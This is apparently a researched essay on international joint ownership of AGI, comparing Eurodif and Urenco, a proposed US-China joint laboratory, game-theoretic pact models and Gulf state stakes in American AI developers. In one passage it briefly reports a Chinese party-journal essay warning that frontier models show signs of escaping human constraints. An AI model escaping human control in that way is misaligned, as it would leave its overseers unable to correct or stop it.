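Iran owned 40% of Sofidif, according to a 1977 report for the US government quoted in FAS's *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*. Its indirect stake in Eurodif was therefore 10%, and a tenth of the plant's output at full capacity would have supplied about ten 900-megawatt reactors. But the stake probably gave Iran little say in Eurodif, because Cogema had a majority in Sofidif. Unless their agreement gave Iran special rights, Cogema could cast Sofidif's votes as well as its own, which together made up 61.5% of the votes in Eurodif.

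In February 1975 Iran also agreed to lend the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion, guaranteed by the French state, according to *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif*, a 1989 judgment by the Court of Cassation, France's highest civil court. In 1977 Iran paid another $180 million towards future enrichment, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*.

### How the stake lost its value

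Iran was the first to break the agreement. After the 1979 revolution, its new government had no interest in nuclear power. It stopped its payments, and in June it told Eurodif that it would buy no enriched uranium. Eurodif estimated that this would cost the company more than 9 billion francs between 1981 and 1990.

Eurodif began arbitration and, in October 1979, gained some security for its claim through a court order freezing France's repayment of Iran's loan. A Paris appeal court sided with Iran in 1982, but the Court of Cassation overturned that decision in 1984 and rejected Iran's final appeals in 1989. It held that a state could not claim immunity for money it had lent for a commercial project when the dispute was about that project. The $1 billion loan thus gave French companies an asset to seize, although Iran might have expected it to provide some power over France.

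The two governments also negotiated outside court. Under an agreement reached in late 1986, France repaid $330 million, according to MEES's *Financial and Banking News*. The Christian Science Monitor's *Hope for hostages in settlement of Iranian loan* reported that French officials hoped Iran would then use its influence to free French hostages in Lebanon. In July 1991 a full settlement was ready to sign when Iran asked for enriched uranium as part of the deal, and France refused. French newspapers noted that Iran had no working nuclear power station and so no obvious civilian use for the fuel, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt*.

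France and Iran settled at the end of 1991, and Iran received $1.6 billion for the loan and interest. US consumer prices were by then about two and a half times their 1975 level, so this was worth only about two thirds of what Iran had lent. Iran kept its indirect share of Eurodif, but France maintained that the fuel contract had expired in 1990 and refused to deliver anything.

Arms Control Today reports that Iran treats this refusal as proof that foreign suppliers are unreliable and uses it to argue for enriching uranium at home. Iranian officials who make this argument leave out their own government's cancellation. Still, Iran did own part of a working enrichment plant but could get no fuel from it. The stake might have made a national plant unnecessary, but it became one of Iran's arguments for building one. Khan supplied Iran with the designs stolen from Urenco.

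### Later plans for joint enrichment

In June 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, appointed an expert group with members from 26 countries, which wrote *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*. The report's most modest suggestions were long-term supply contracts and an IAEA guarantee of fuel supply. It also suggested converting national plants to joint ownership, building new joint plants and, if nuclear power kept expanding, organising the fuel cycle by region or continent. Countries would join voluntarily and, in return for guaranteed fuel, would not build their own enrichment plants, at least while the supply contract lasted.

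The group thought governments were unlikely to agree soon to allow enrichment only in joint plants. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them but kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology. The group expected them to give up part of that right only if the same rule applied to the nuclear powers and those powers did more to disarm. Countries outside a US-led AGI company might likewise resist a ban on training large models if the company's members were still training their own.

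The IAEA experts wrote that earlier plans for shared nuclear facilities had failed, partly because the economic benefits were seldom large enough and partly because of national pride. The market was also working well. Within two years, one Finnish power station had bought uranium from mines in seven countries and enrichment from three companies. A country with that much choice has little need to own an enrichment plant or a share in one. Still, in 2011 Frank von Hippel proposed putting every enrichment plant under multinational control to make it harder for countries like Iran to justify national plants, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Rethinking Multinational Consortia* (2011).

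Russia has tried something closer to Eurodif. In the mid-2000s it proposed that Iran give up enrichment at home and join a venture to enrich uranium in Russia. Iran sent mixed signals, and Arms Control Today suggests that the Eurodif dispute may have made it reluctant. In 2007 Russia set up the International Uranium Enrichment Center at Angarsk, in Siberia, with Kazakhstan as its first partner. The Congressional Research Service's *Managing the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2011) lists the centre among schemes to assure countries of enrichment services. Partners have a right to fuel but no access to the technology, so they depend on Russia much as Iran depended on France.

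A regional consortium came up in talks between Iran and the United States in 2025 and again in February 2026, when Iranian officials gave conflicting accounts. One told Reuters that Iran would "seriously consider" joining if the United States recognised its right to enrich uranium and lifted sanctions, according to Mint's *Iran signals willingness to make nuclear concessions in exchange for sanctions relief*. But an Iranian diplomat said that a regional arrangement was not under discussion, according to Shahla's *US accepts Iran's bid to maintain uranium enrichment, ISNA says*. Later that month, i24NEWS's *Iran to propose to US a temporary halt to uranium enrichment* described a plan for Iran to suspend most nuclear activity for three to five years and then join a consortium. Iran would keep a little low-level enrichment for medical research. American negotiators were demanding that Iran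 permanently dismantle its three main nuclear sites.

Iran and the United States disagreed about the purpose of a shared plant. Iran offered to join one in return for recognition of its right to enrich, while the United States wanted Iran to stop enriching.

The talks had produced no consortium by late November. In mid-November, Iran's foreign ministry said it had held no recent nuclear talks and did not plan to suspend or reduce enrichment, according to *Iran Has Not Been Holding Talks Concerning Its Nuclear Program Lately* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026) reported on 21 November that negotiations had stalled over Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium.

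### Why Urenco lasted

Urenco's partners each had centrifuge expertise and a veto, and in time each had a plant on its own territory. A partner cut off by the others could still have enriched uranium. In Eurodif, Iran had only a contract and a claim on money in France. The IAEA experts thought Urenco's model suited partners that already had know-how. They preferred Eurodif's model when most partners had none, because it did not spread the technology.

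But lack of access to the technology cannot fully explain what happened to Iran, since Belgium, Italy and Spain also lacked access and still got a secure supply from Eurodif. When Italy's nuclear programme fell behind and it needed less fuel, it negotiated a cut in its share from 25% to 16.25%. Iran also wanted to buy less, but it stopped paying while its relations with France were collapsing. The arrangement worked for allies but gave Iran no protection once it became an adversary. Urenco's three governments have been allies throughout its existence, so its success is only weak evidence that a similar partnership between the United States and China could survive.

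Eurodif may still have kept some countries from building their own plants. The IAEA experts' 2005 list of countries with enrichment facilities includes France and Iran but not Belgium, Italy or Spain. Belgium and Italy had both offered sites for the Eurodif plant, so they had some interest in hosting one. But they could also buy enriched uranium elsewhere, and might never have paid for a plant by themselves.

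### Where the comparison with AI fails

Several countries can benefit from fuel for power stations at once. Britain was no worse off when Urenco supplied a German reactor. But a lead in AGI could give one state power over the others, so partners in a shared AGI project would have more reason than Urenco's member countries did to keep projects of their own.

Leaks would also matter more with AGI. After Khan stole instructions for building centrifuges, Pakistan still had to build them, find uranium and learn to run a plant. Someone who copied the weights of an AGI model would have the finished system and could run as many copies as the available chips allowed.

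A stake without access to the technology might also be worth less in an AGI company than it was in Eurodif. France could supply fuel without revealing how its membranes worked, and a partner could store that fuel in case relations worsened. An AGI company could let members use a model over the internet without giving them the weights, but members could not stockpile that access, and the host could end it at any time.

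Enrichment is easier to check than AI training. Inspectors can measure the uranium that enters and leaves a plant, and tiny particles in the surroundings can show whether the operators have enriched it beyond the level they declared. Inspectors can do this without studying the centrifuges, whose design the owners want to protect. Finding a secret plant is harder, because enough centrifuges to make material for a bomb would fit in a large conference room. A data centre that can train a frontier model is much harder to hide, but a visitor cannot tell what its chips are computing by looking at the building. To check whether a partner was secretly training its own AGI, inspectors might need to see its software and training records, which contain the secrets that developers most want to protect.

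## A joint US-China laboratory

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes that the United States share AGI on equal terms with China, its main rival. Goldstein, a philosopher, and Salib, a law professor, want the two governments to back a single laboratory that would be the best in the world. One possibility, which they call OpenSeek, is a merger of OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek. By contrast, MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI would give China no founding role, and Urenco's three partners have always been allies.

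### The argument for sharing everything

The argument starts from the danger of a race to build AGI. Goldstein and Salib expect the winner to gain enough military power to annihilate the loser if war broke out. A country that saw itself falling behind might attack while it still could. Both sides would also be tempted to cut corners on safety.

They think disarmament, the traditional alternative, would require countries to sacrifice too much. When the United States and Russia agreed to limit their nuclear arsenals in the New START treaty, each could spend the savings on something else. But the same AI models that have military uses could also cure diseases and speed up economic growth, so a country that gave them up would lose those benefits too.

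The proposal for a joint laboratory relies on the fact that software costs almost nothing to copy. Whichever country is ahead can give its rival a copy of its best model and still have the original. If it always did so, nobody would gain a decisive advantage by being first. But it could secretly keep a better model and hand over a worse one. The joint laboratory is meant to solve this problem. As long as the laboratory stays ahead of every other developer, each government knows that no model is better than the one it has.

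Copying a model may be cheap, but the leader loses its lead by giving the model away. Goldstein and Salib accept this and describe it as "giving up a shot at ruling the world". Their case against disarmament also applies only to giving up frontier AI altogether, and the two countries could instead agree to develop it more slowly. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the United States and China act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The deal would include total research transparency, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

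### What each country would get

*DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) had set out terms for profits and control seven weeks earlier. The table combines the two articles.

| Part of the stake | Proposed terms |
|---|---|
| Profits | Equal shares, collected as tax revenue |
| Control | Equal, with one American and one Chinese chief executive |
| Technology | One base model, with an American and a Chinese version |
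| Computing power for running the models | Split roughly equally |
| Funding | Both governments direct their AI investment to the laboratory |

Unlike shares in AGI Corp, these terms would divide strategic position as well as money. In the earlier example where position made up half the prize, splitting only the money left enmity at two thirds. Equal access to the best model and equal means of running it could reduce enmity to zero if each side trusted the other to keep to the terms.

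The computing power could be the hardest part for the leading country to give up. If the United States had five times as much as China for running models, an equal split would require it to hand over 40% of its total. Goldstein and Salib include this term because a model is of little use to a country that can run only one copy for every 10,000 its rival can run.

They leave many details open, including what OpenAI's shareholders would receive, where the data centres would be, and what would happen to the model if one country left. They also seem to let other companies compete, as long as the joint laboratory stays ahead. The two governments would therefore have to outspend the American companies or hold them back.

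### Which country needs persuading

Under OGI, the difficulty was persuading a rival state to give up its project. An equal partnership is harder to sell to the leader. To adapt the OGI calculation, suppose a country gets half of the prize if it joins the laboratory and nothing if it races and loses. As before, q is its chance of winning a race, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that AGI is safe without a race and with one. The country does better by joining if

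p₁/2 > p₂q.

A country with less than a 50% chance of winning the race should join the laboratory even if racing adds no danger. A leader with a 75% chance should join only if racing reduces the probability of safe AGI by more than a third, for example from 90% to below 60%. For a leader with a 90% chance, the reduction would have to exceed 44%.

Countries may fear defeat more than they value victory, which would make joining the laboratory more attractive. Goldstein and Salib imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is killed. A runner with a 9.5-mile head start has good reason to race, but two runners who start level would do better to cancel. They conclude that if DeepSeek had brought China level with the United States in early 2025, the United States should have become more willing to cooperate. By the same reasoning, the United States would find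 the laboratory less attractive the further ahead it believed it was.

Each country's decision also depends on what it expects the other to do. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) starts with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. It argues that supporters of racing underestimate its dangers and overestimate the winner's ability to dominate everyone else. Correcting these errors and including the benefits of cooperation turns the game into a stag hunt, in which each country prefers restraint if it expects restraint from the other.

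In the final version of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's game, each country gets 5 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. With those numbers, a country does better by holding back if it thinks its rival is more than one third likely to do the same. The numbers are meant only as a ranking, so the one-third threshold is not an estimate. But because the game is a stag hunt, inspections can be useful without providing certainty. In a prisoner's dilemma, a country would race even if it were sure its rival would hold back.

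### Sharing discoveries while keeping the lead

A leader that refuses an equal partnership might still share some of its technology. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models such a pact between two states. In the model, each AI discovery brings benefits in every later period and might also produce transformative AI, the paper's term for a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation. Research also sometimes causes accidents that hurt both states.

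Under the pact, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader eventually reaches the breakthrough and keeps it. If either side breaks the terms, both abandon the pact for good. No outside authority enforces it, so it lasts only if both sides prefer it to a race. In Stafford and Trager's main numerical example, whether they do depends on the size of the gap.

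| How far behind the laggard is | Laggard's choice | Leader's choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | Race | Share | Race |
| 2 discoveries | Stay out | Share | The pact holds |
| 3 or more | Stay out | Stop sharing | Race |

In the example, winning the race instead of losing it is worth 5 a period, or 100 in total after discounting. By staying out, the laggard saves 1.25 a period in research costs and accidents, and the leader's gifts replace nearly all the discoveries the laggard would have made. The laggard's chance of winning the 100 is worth more than this saving if it is one discovery behind, but less if it is two behind.

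The leader can gain 0.45 a period, or 9 in total, by withholding a discovery. If it were certain to win, it would lose only about 7 in the race that followed, through extra accidents and the laggard's slightly faster progress. A leader that feels safe therefore stops sharing. When the laggard is only two discoveries behind, the leader keeps sharing because it would otherwise risk losing the 100.

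Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect, because the gap must be neither too small nor too large. Lower stakes can make the pact impossible, because the leader then has too little to fear. If the penalty for losing falls from 4 a period to 1, the leader refuses to share at any gap. The pact can also fail if ordinary AI is too profitable, since both sides then want more discoveries for themselves. Anthropic's fast-growing revenue suggests this is a serious possibility. If ordinary AI is worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up even without a pact.

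Purely financial stakes also have a weakness in the model. If the leader pays the laggard to stay out, the gap between them grows. Once the laggard is too far behind to threaten a race, the leader can stop paying. The laggard foresees this and would resume its research before then. The leader foresees that too and would stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning repeats until neither side will agree to a deal at all. Sharing discoveries avoids this because it keeps the laggard close enough to return to the race. Payments unravel when discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is a long way off. In some other cases, payments work and sharing does not.

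The pact can sometimes survive secrecy. A laggard that researched in secret could not openly use what it found, and an accident would expose the research. If the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share one at fixed intervals. But the leader might have nothing new to share after a run of bad luck, and the laggard could not tell whether the leader was unlucky or cheating.

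Stafford and Trager use the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent, interpreting it as a trade of civilian technology for restraint. About 40 countries can build nuclear weapons and nine have, although alliances also discouraged some from trying. But some of the research Stafford and Trager cite finds that civilian help makes countries more likely to pursue weapons. A similar AI pact would also require China to let the United States reach AGI first and keep it, which Beijing would probably find harder to accept than half of a joint laboratory.

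### Secret projects and stolen models

The joint laboratory would work only if neither country had a better system elsewhere. Goldstein and Salib argue that the most powerful systems will need large facilities that are easy to notice. Each government would need to know only about models in the other country that might be better than the laboratory's.

In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh writes that a US-China deal could collapse if either side suspected the other of hiding chips or of using declared chips for forbidden training. To guard against hidden chips, Marsh suggests a registry of AI chips, which the United States could start using its own intelligence services to compile, because data centres are large and run hot. To prevent forbidden training, engineers could develop equipment that lets a data centre run approved models but not train new ones. Marsh warns that verification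 will get harder as China makes more of its own chips.

This equipment would be especially useful for a joint laboratory. Each country would have a copy of the best model and half of the chips for running it, which would give it a strong start on a secret project. Unless something prevented the governments from training on those chips, the laboratory could make independent projects easier.

Theft between the partners is a smaller problem, since they would already have the same model. Goldstein and Salib count leaks between American and Chinese researchers as an advantage. But a researcher could take the laboratory's methods home to a national project or sell them to a third country, as Khan did with Urenco's centrifuge designs. On the other hand, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think AI companies cannot yet protect their models from theft by well-resourced states. If China could steal an American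 model anyway, the United States would lose less by sharing it.

### Deadlock and military use

Equal control would let either country block a system it considered unsafe, which is far more protection than a minority shareholder would have under OGI. But each country could block everything else too, so a government with a promising secret project could keep refusing to approve the laboratory's next model until its own was better. Goldstein and Salib do not propose a tie-breaking vote. Requiring unanimous decisions works for Urenco's governments, but a delay there does not threaten to leave one of them powerless against another.

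The laboratory would not keep AI out of warfare either. Goldstein and Salib hope to preserve the balance of power by strengthening both countries at once, but countries outside the partnership would face two much stronger superpowers. The laboratory would also need cooperation in the areas where it is hardest to get, judging by a collection of essays from Tsinghua University in Beijing. Qi Haotian writes there that neither country is willing or likely to make concessions on military AI on its own initiative (Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*). Sun Chenghao expects little openness about nuclear weapons and other strategic capabilities in the near term, and recommends working on less sensitive subjects.

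### Whether either government wants it

China may not be racing to build AGI, whose benefits the laboratory would divide. In the same collection, Lu Chuanying writes that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI, and that its policy focuses on spreading AI through industry and government. Chan (2026) told a US congressional committee much the same in *China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge*. If they are right, Beijing might prefer the computing power to a half share in an AGI project.

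Fear of losing control of AI could give China another reason to cooperate. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

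Chinese scholars who favour cooperation propose smaller steps. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua suggests better communication about major incidents and joint discussions of safety testing. Sun says cooperation should not create a "G2", a world run by two powers, and other countries might see an equal laboratory that way. In Washington, the Center for American Progress suggests an emergency "AI red phone" and a joint declaration that both sides should share alignment research publicly. These measures would provide some of the laboratory's safety benefits without giving away the American lead.

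American sceptics doubt that even limited agreements would work. NIPP (2026), a defence think tank, argues that China would not obey shared rules and, being behind, would gain if everyone else slowed down. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that access to American algorithms and time to catch up would attract China to a deal, but that these are the terms Washington would be most likely to reject. It adds that Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Friedman's objection applies even more strongly to a laboratory designed to make the two countries equal.

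The US and Chinese governments have at least begun to talk about AI. At their September summit in Washington, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also established a regular dialogue. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

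Meanwhile, both governments have been trying to keep their technology from each other. On 8 September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) lists DeepSeek, which Goldstein and Salib suggested merging with OpenAI, as one of the six. Distillation is common and not itself illegal, but the accusation would make such a merger harder to defend in Washington, even if the US did not restrict Chinese investors.

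On 16 October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology that is already public, so it would not affect DeepSeek's openly released models, but it might cover unpublished methods that Chinese researchers would bring to a joint laboratory. Beijing could exempt a project it part-owned, but the draft suggests that China, too, has technology it does not want to share.

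The equal split of computing power looks even further away. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, called advanced chips "the crown jewels of American technology" and said they were not part of the September talks, according to ABP Live's *Trump Hails 'Very Productive' Talks With Xi Jinping, Says 'Tremendous Things' Ahead*. The United States licenses some sales, including those of Nvidia's H200 processors, but Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that it would continue to restrict sales of advanced chips to China, as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reported. Under Goldstein and Salib's plan, the United States would have to help China obtain as much computing power for the joint models as it had itself.

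## States as shareholders today: Gulf funds and the American public-stake plan

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China but licenses them to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), whose state funds own parts of leading American developers. These holdings are the closest existing example of the wide foreign shareholding that Bostrom recommends. In 2026 American politicians also began discussing a stake for US citizens. Neither the Gulf investments nor the American proposal was designed to slow the race to build AGI, but the investments offer some evidence on whether a state that owns part of a developer builds less of its own AI.

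### Who owns what

MGX, an investment company that Abu Dhabi set up in 2024, has bought stakes in the American developers OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It joined OpenAI's October 2024 funding round, and The Next Web's *Trump wants the American public to own a piece of OpenAI* names it as a co-leader of the round that closed in March 2026. It also joined Anthropic's $65 billion round, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). Semafor's *Saudi’s HUMAIN invests $3B in Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) lists MGX and the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) among the investors in xAI's last round before its merger with SpaceX.

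The Saudi stake is easier to measure. In February 2026 HUMAIN, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF), announced that it had invested $3 billion in xAI. HUMAIN called itself a "significant minority shareholder", but SpaceX bought xAI that month and HUMAIN's holding became SpaceX shares. EnterpriseAM cites a Bloomberg estimate that these shares amounted to 0.24% of the merged company, then worth $1.25 trillion.

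| State investor | Developer | What it bought |
|---|---|---|
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | OpenAI | Part of the October 2024 round, and co-led the March 2026 round |
| MGX | Anthropic | Part of a $65 billion round in 2026 |
| MGX | xAI, now in SpaceX | Part of a $20 billion round in January 2026 |
| QIA (Qatar) | Anthropic | Part of a $13 billion round in September 2025 |
| QIA | xAI, now in SpaceX | Part of the same $20 billion round |
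| HUMAIN (Saudi Arabia) | xAI, now in SpaceX | $3 billion of the same round |

Gulf investors may have bought more when SpaceX listed its shares in June. Zawya's *Gulf sovereign funds line up multibillion-dollar bids for SpaceX IPO* reported interest from Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Qatar. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Gulf Investors Shape Wall Street's Biggest-Ever IPO* (2026) called Gulf investors the "backbone" of the offering, but the newspaper is Saudi-owned and may be overstating the investors' role.

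These stakes seem to carry little control. HUMAIN's announcement mentions no board seat or special vote. Investors valued Anthropic at about $965 billion in mid-2026, so the entire $65 billion round would have bought a little under 7% of the company. MGX was only one of the investors, so it would have bought less.

The founders' special share at Anthropic further reduces an outside investor's influence, since a fund with 5% of the ordinary voting shares would have only about 2.5% of the votes. If the company that holds the special share has fewer than three founders left in it for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the share disappears, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The fund's votes would then rise to about 5%, but Anthropic's independent trust could still choose most of the board. In *Anthropic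 Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi expects the share to end well after the date by which Anthropic anticipates runaway AI progress.

MGX will profit if any of the three developers succeeds, so Abu Dhabi has a reason to want an American company to win, but no particular reason to want the American companies to slow down.

### Why developers took the money

The companies took Gulf money mainly because they need a lot of capital. OpenAI had $5.7 billion of revenue in the first quarter of 2026 and spent $2.22 for every dollar it earned, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Administration Reportedly In Talks For U.S. Government Stake In OpenAI*. That means it lost about $7 billion that quarter. The state funds of Kuwait, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE control more than $4 trillion, according to ServerNews' *Humain из Саудовской Аравии инвестировала $3 млрд в стартап xAI Илона Маска*, which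 cites Bloomberg.

Anthropic had reservations about Gulf investment. When the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its Anthropic shares in 2024, Anthropic reportedly ruled out Saudi Arabia as a buyer on national security grounds. An Abu Dhabi state company bought the largest block. In a memo that leaked in July 2025, Dario Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek Gulf investment after all. He thought the region could supply $100 billion or more, and that staying at the frontier would be much harder without that money. He was unhappy that authoritarian rulers would profit, but wrote that it was difficult to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success.

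Amodei wanted purely financial investors, and he distinguished their stakes from large data centres in the Gulf, which he thought could give authoritarian governments dangerous power. He also worried that investors could gain informal influence by holding out the prospect of more money in later rounds, which a fund can do even if it has no votes.

That threat is probably weaker now. By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still had about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to thezvi's reading of its share registration. It has since raised more by going public. But The Tech Portal reported that Anthropic must pay $69.8 billion of its purchase commitments within a year, so it may need new investors again soon.

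Gulf money has also helped fund the race to build AGI. HUMAIN bought $3 billion of new shares from xAI, 15% of the $20 billion round. Verdict's *HUMAIN takes minority stake in xAI with $3bn investment* reported that xAI allocated the proceeds to new models, computing infrastructure and research. If HUMAIN had instead bought existing shares from another investor, as one reader of Bostrom's proposal suggested governments should, xAI would not have received the money.

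### Whether the Gulf states scaled back

Saudi Arabia expanded its own AI plans around the time it invested in xAI. HUMAIN, which launched in May 2025, agreed with xAI that November to develop more than 500 megawatts of data-centre capacity and deploy its Grok models in the kingdom. Around the time of the investment, HUMAIN also signed a non-binding agreement for up to $1.2 billion in financing for as much as 250 megawatts of data centres. ServerNews also lists a HUMAIN joint venture with AMD and Cisco, and a plan with Amazon's cloud business to install up to 150,000 AI chips in Riyadh.

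HUMAIN also continues to develop its own models, which it described in its investment announcement as including some of the most advanced Arabic language models from the Arab world. TAG24's *Elon Musk's xAI scores massive investment from Saudi Arabia's Humain* reported that low oil prices had made Riyadh rethink some of its largest building projects, and that it was scaling back luxury resorts on the Red Sea. The kingdom seems to have protected its AI programme while cutting spending elsewhere.

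The UAE's record is more mixed. In September 2023 Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B, then one of the largest models that anyone could download. The Falcon models it released over the next two years were much smaller, with at most 34 billion parameters, compared with 180 billion. This apparent retreat from the frontier began five months before MGX invested in OpenAI, with an 11-billion-parameter model in May 2024. In September 2025 an Abu Dhabi university and the Emirati company G42 released K2 Think, which they built on an open Chinese model.

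In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced a campus in Abu Dhabi with room for five gigawatts of data centres. G42 is building one gigawatt of this for a project with OpenAI. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and HUMAIN each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips.

Saudi Arabia and the UAE both kept building their own models after they invested, but this is weak evidence of how a stake would affect a serious competitor, because neither was ever close to building AGI first. Their models serve mainly to support local languages, develop skills and reduce dependence on foreign suppliers, and a share of xAI's profits does not serve any of these purposes.

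The stakes were also too small to change much. In the version of Tan's model with a one-way stake, a 0.24% share raises its holder's threshold value for launching from 2 to about 2.005. By the calculation used for OGI, even a state with a 1% chance of building AGI first would have reason to stop because of such a share only if it expected its own project to cut the chance of safe AGI by more than 80%.

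It is also difficult to separate the effect of the shares from that of the chips. Within about two years, the Gulf states received American technology, American customers for their data centres and shares in American companies. Chips make it easier to train models domestically, which could hide a small discouraging effect from the shares. Much of the data centres' capacity will also run American models, so a state that gains computing power by hosting OpenAI's computers has not necessarily expanded its own AGI project.

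The US government got concessions from the Gulf. In 2024 G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment and give up its Chinese investments as it secured $1.5 billion from Microsoft and access to American technology. The deal may have kept Abu Dhabi from working more closely with a Chinese developer, which would matter to the race between the United States and China. But G42 made these promises as part of an American investment in an Emirati company, before MGX acquired its shares in American companies.

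### Limits on foreign shareholders

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, examines foreign investments for risks to national security. The president can block an investment or order the investor to sell. CFIUS can review any deal that gives a foreigner control of an American business. Under a 2018 law it can also review smaller investments in companies that deal with critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. It can do so if the investor gets a seat or an observer on the board, access to unpublished technical information, or a part in important decisions about the technology or data.

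A state fund that wants only profits can usually avoid this review by taking none of those rights, which makes financial stakes relatively easy to arrange. But the review also discourages foreign governments from seeking the rights they would need to find out whether a developer was being careless, or to do something about it. Amodei's preference for purely financial investors has the same effect.

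Chinese investors face more obstacles. A presidential memorandum of February 2025, *America First Investment Policy*, directed the government to use CFIUS and other powers to restrict investment in American technology by people and companies affiliated with China. It promised investors from allied countries easier access, depending on how far they distanced themselves from China. It still welcomed passive investment from all foreigners, so it did not completely ban Chinese shareholders. Beijing also limits how much Chinese citizens can invest abroad.

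Since September 2025, Anthropic has also refused to serve companies more than 50% owned by companies from China or other countries where it does not offer its models. A Chinese fund with shares in Anthropic could therefore profit from models that the companies it controls at home cannot use.

### What a stock-market listing changes

A private company can choose its investors, as Anthropic did when it ruled out Saudi Arabia in 2024. Once its shares trade on an exchange, a foreign fund can buy them without asking the company. Anthropic sold 980 million shares in its November listing (The Korea Times, *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*, 2026) and set aside up to 20% of the offering for individual investors (Revell, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026). Many more Americans may soon own a little of Anthropic through index funds in their retirement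 accounts (Revell, *Anthropic makes stock market debut*, 2026).

A listing also makes large holdings easier to see. American securities rules require investors to disclose when they own more than 5% of a listed class of voting shares, and large investment managers must report their holdings every quarter. These rules do not yet apply to holdings in OpenAI, which plans to list in 2027.

Existing investors cannot sell immediately, and those holding more than 0.5% of Anthropic may have to wait up to a year. At the offer price of $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion, not counting shares it may issue later, so the longer wait would apply to a fund with a stake above about $5.5 billion. After that, a Gulf fund can sell its stake and take the profit. A state that might sell its shares next year has less reason to give up a project meant to last decades.

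### Plans for an American stake

The American proposals would give shares to the public instead of selling them to foreign states. Sam Altman suggested government stakes in major AI companies to the Trump administration in early 2025. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund", which would invest in long-term, diversified assets and distribute the returns to citizens, including those who own no investments. OpenAI might donate some of its shares to start the fund. In early June Trump confirmed the discussions and said that with such a plan "the American public essentially becomes a partner".

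The donation would be between 1% and 5% of OpenAI, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, 5% would be worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each American. If the fund paid out 5% of its value each year, each person would get about $6 a year. OpenAI could donate more later, and the fund could own other assets, but the first donation would not give citizens a large financial interest in AGI.

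Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own a much larger stake. The American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which he introduced on 18 June, would impose a one-time 50% tax, paid in shares, on the stock of companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales. New companies would owe the tax when they reached that threshold. According to AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026), a seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would manage the fund and vote its shares. The government would have equal representation on each company's board, according to PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes*.

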